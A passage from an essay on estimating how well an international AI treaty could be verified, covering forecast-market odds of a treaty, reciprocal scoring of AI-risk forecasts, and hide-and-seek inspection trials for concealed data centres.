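The first two forecasts imply almost the same yearly rate. A 9% chance over about two and a half years is a hazard of 0.037 a year, and 23% over nearly eight years is 0.034. The Manifold market is small, so the similarity could be a coincidence. The two forecasts from August 2025 suggest that membership, which usually also requires ratification, is about three-fifths as likely as a signature.

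Small groups of forecasters can also change their minds considerably. In January 2025, the 19 forecasters on Metaculus' *Will any AI regulation treaty that controls or monitors AI development* put the chance of a signature before 2035 at 59%, but by August the forecast had fallen to 40%. In Metaculus' *Will the US and China be party to any AI regulation treaty* (2024), the estimated chance that both countries would be party to a treaty by 2035 also fell, from 30% in early July 2025 to 25% in August.

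All these figures predate the autumn 2026 talks between Trump and Xi. Most would also count an unenforceable agreement. Only the Manifold question explicitly requires enforcement, so the others can't serve as the weights for a verified agreement.

### Rewarding people for predicting each other

The Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament used reciprocal scoring for distant events, which means it rewarded participants for predicting each other's answers. The best predictors gave lower estimates of the risk, but figures from Hadshar show that the difference was much larger among the experts. The median probability of an AI catastrophe by 2100 was 1.82% for the best-scoring fifth of superforecasters and 2.13% for all superforecasters. Among AI experts, it was 3% for the best-scoring fifth and 12% for the whole group.

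That might suggest the better forecasters among the experts were less worried, but only five experts were in the top fifth. Hadshar cites evidence that people who do well at reciprocal scoring also forecast the near future better, but says it is unclear whether this holds for events decades away.

Reciprocal scoring can't correct a mistake that everyone shares. If a whole field believes that inspectors would find 80% of hidden sites when they would really find 30%, the person who predicts 80% gets the best score. A survey could reduce this problem by asking participants to predict what a separate panel will say after seeing the results of a year of trial inspections. Participants' scores would then depend partly on what the inspections found.

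Along similar lines, some researchers have designed betting markets that settle without anyone learning the true answer. *Carroll Mechanisms* (2026) concludes that such markets can be truthful only if the participants share a common prior, meaning that they would hold the same beliefs given the same evidence. People who disagree about AI treaties have often read the same papers, so they probably don't meet this condition.

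### Letting one team hide and another search

The detection probability most needs a direct test, and members could measure it by hiding things for inspectors to find. The organisation that prepares to enforce the nuclear test ban did something similar in 2014. It ran a five-week exercise in Jordan, in which inspectors searched almost 1,000 square kilometres for signs of a simulated explosion.

For AI, the hiding team wouldn't always need expensive chips. A warehouse full of electric heaters uses power and gives off heat much as a data centre does, so it could test detection by satellite and power records. To test purchase records, the team would have to place real orders for chips through front companies. The team should hide sites of several sizes, because Koopmanschap and Barten expect the search for hidden chips to be the first part of an agreement to fail as the sites that matter get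 smaller. The organisers should also count how many buildings the searchers wrongly identify as hidden sites.

A few trials can't measure d precisely. If the searchers find 12 of 20 sites, the best estimate is 60%, but the 95% interval runs from about 39% to 78%. If the chance of a project was 10% before a search, finding nothing would then lower it to between 2.4% and 6.3%. With 60 of 100 sites found in the trials, that range narrows to between 3.3% and 5.3%. Even a perfect result leaves some doubt, since searchers who miss a quarter of all sites would still find ten out of ten about 6% of the time.

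Exercises are probably worst at measuring how likely informants are to reveal a project. The staff of a pretend project have no reason to betray it, and they don't risk prison if they do. Results from satellites and purchase records should therefore apply to real projects better than results from interviews. A real project also lasts for years, which gives inspectors more time to find it but gives the state more time to get better at hiding it.

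Members would also have to decide how much to publish. Cheats could learn from a full report which methods fail, but complete secrecy would leave outsiders unable to judge how much to trust a search that finds nothing. Members could publish the share of sites found at each size and the number of false accusations, but keep the methods secret. A high share would also discourage governments that had been counting on inspectors to miss them.
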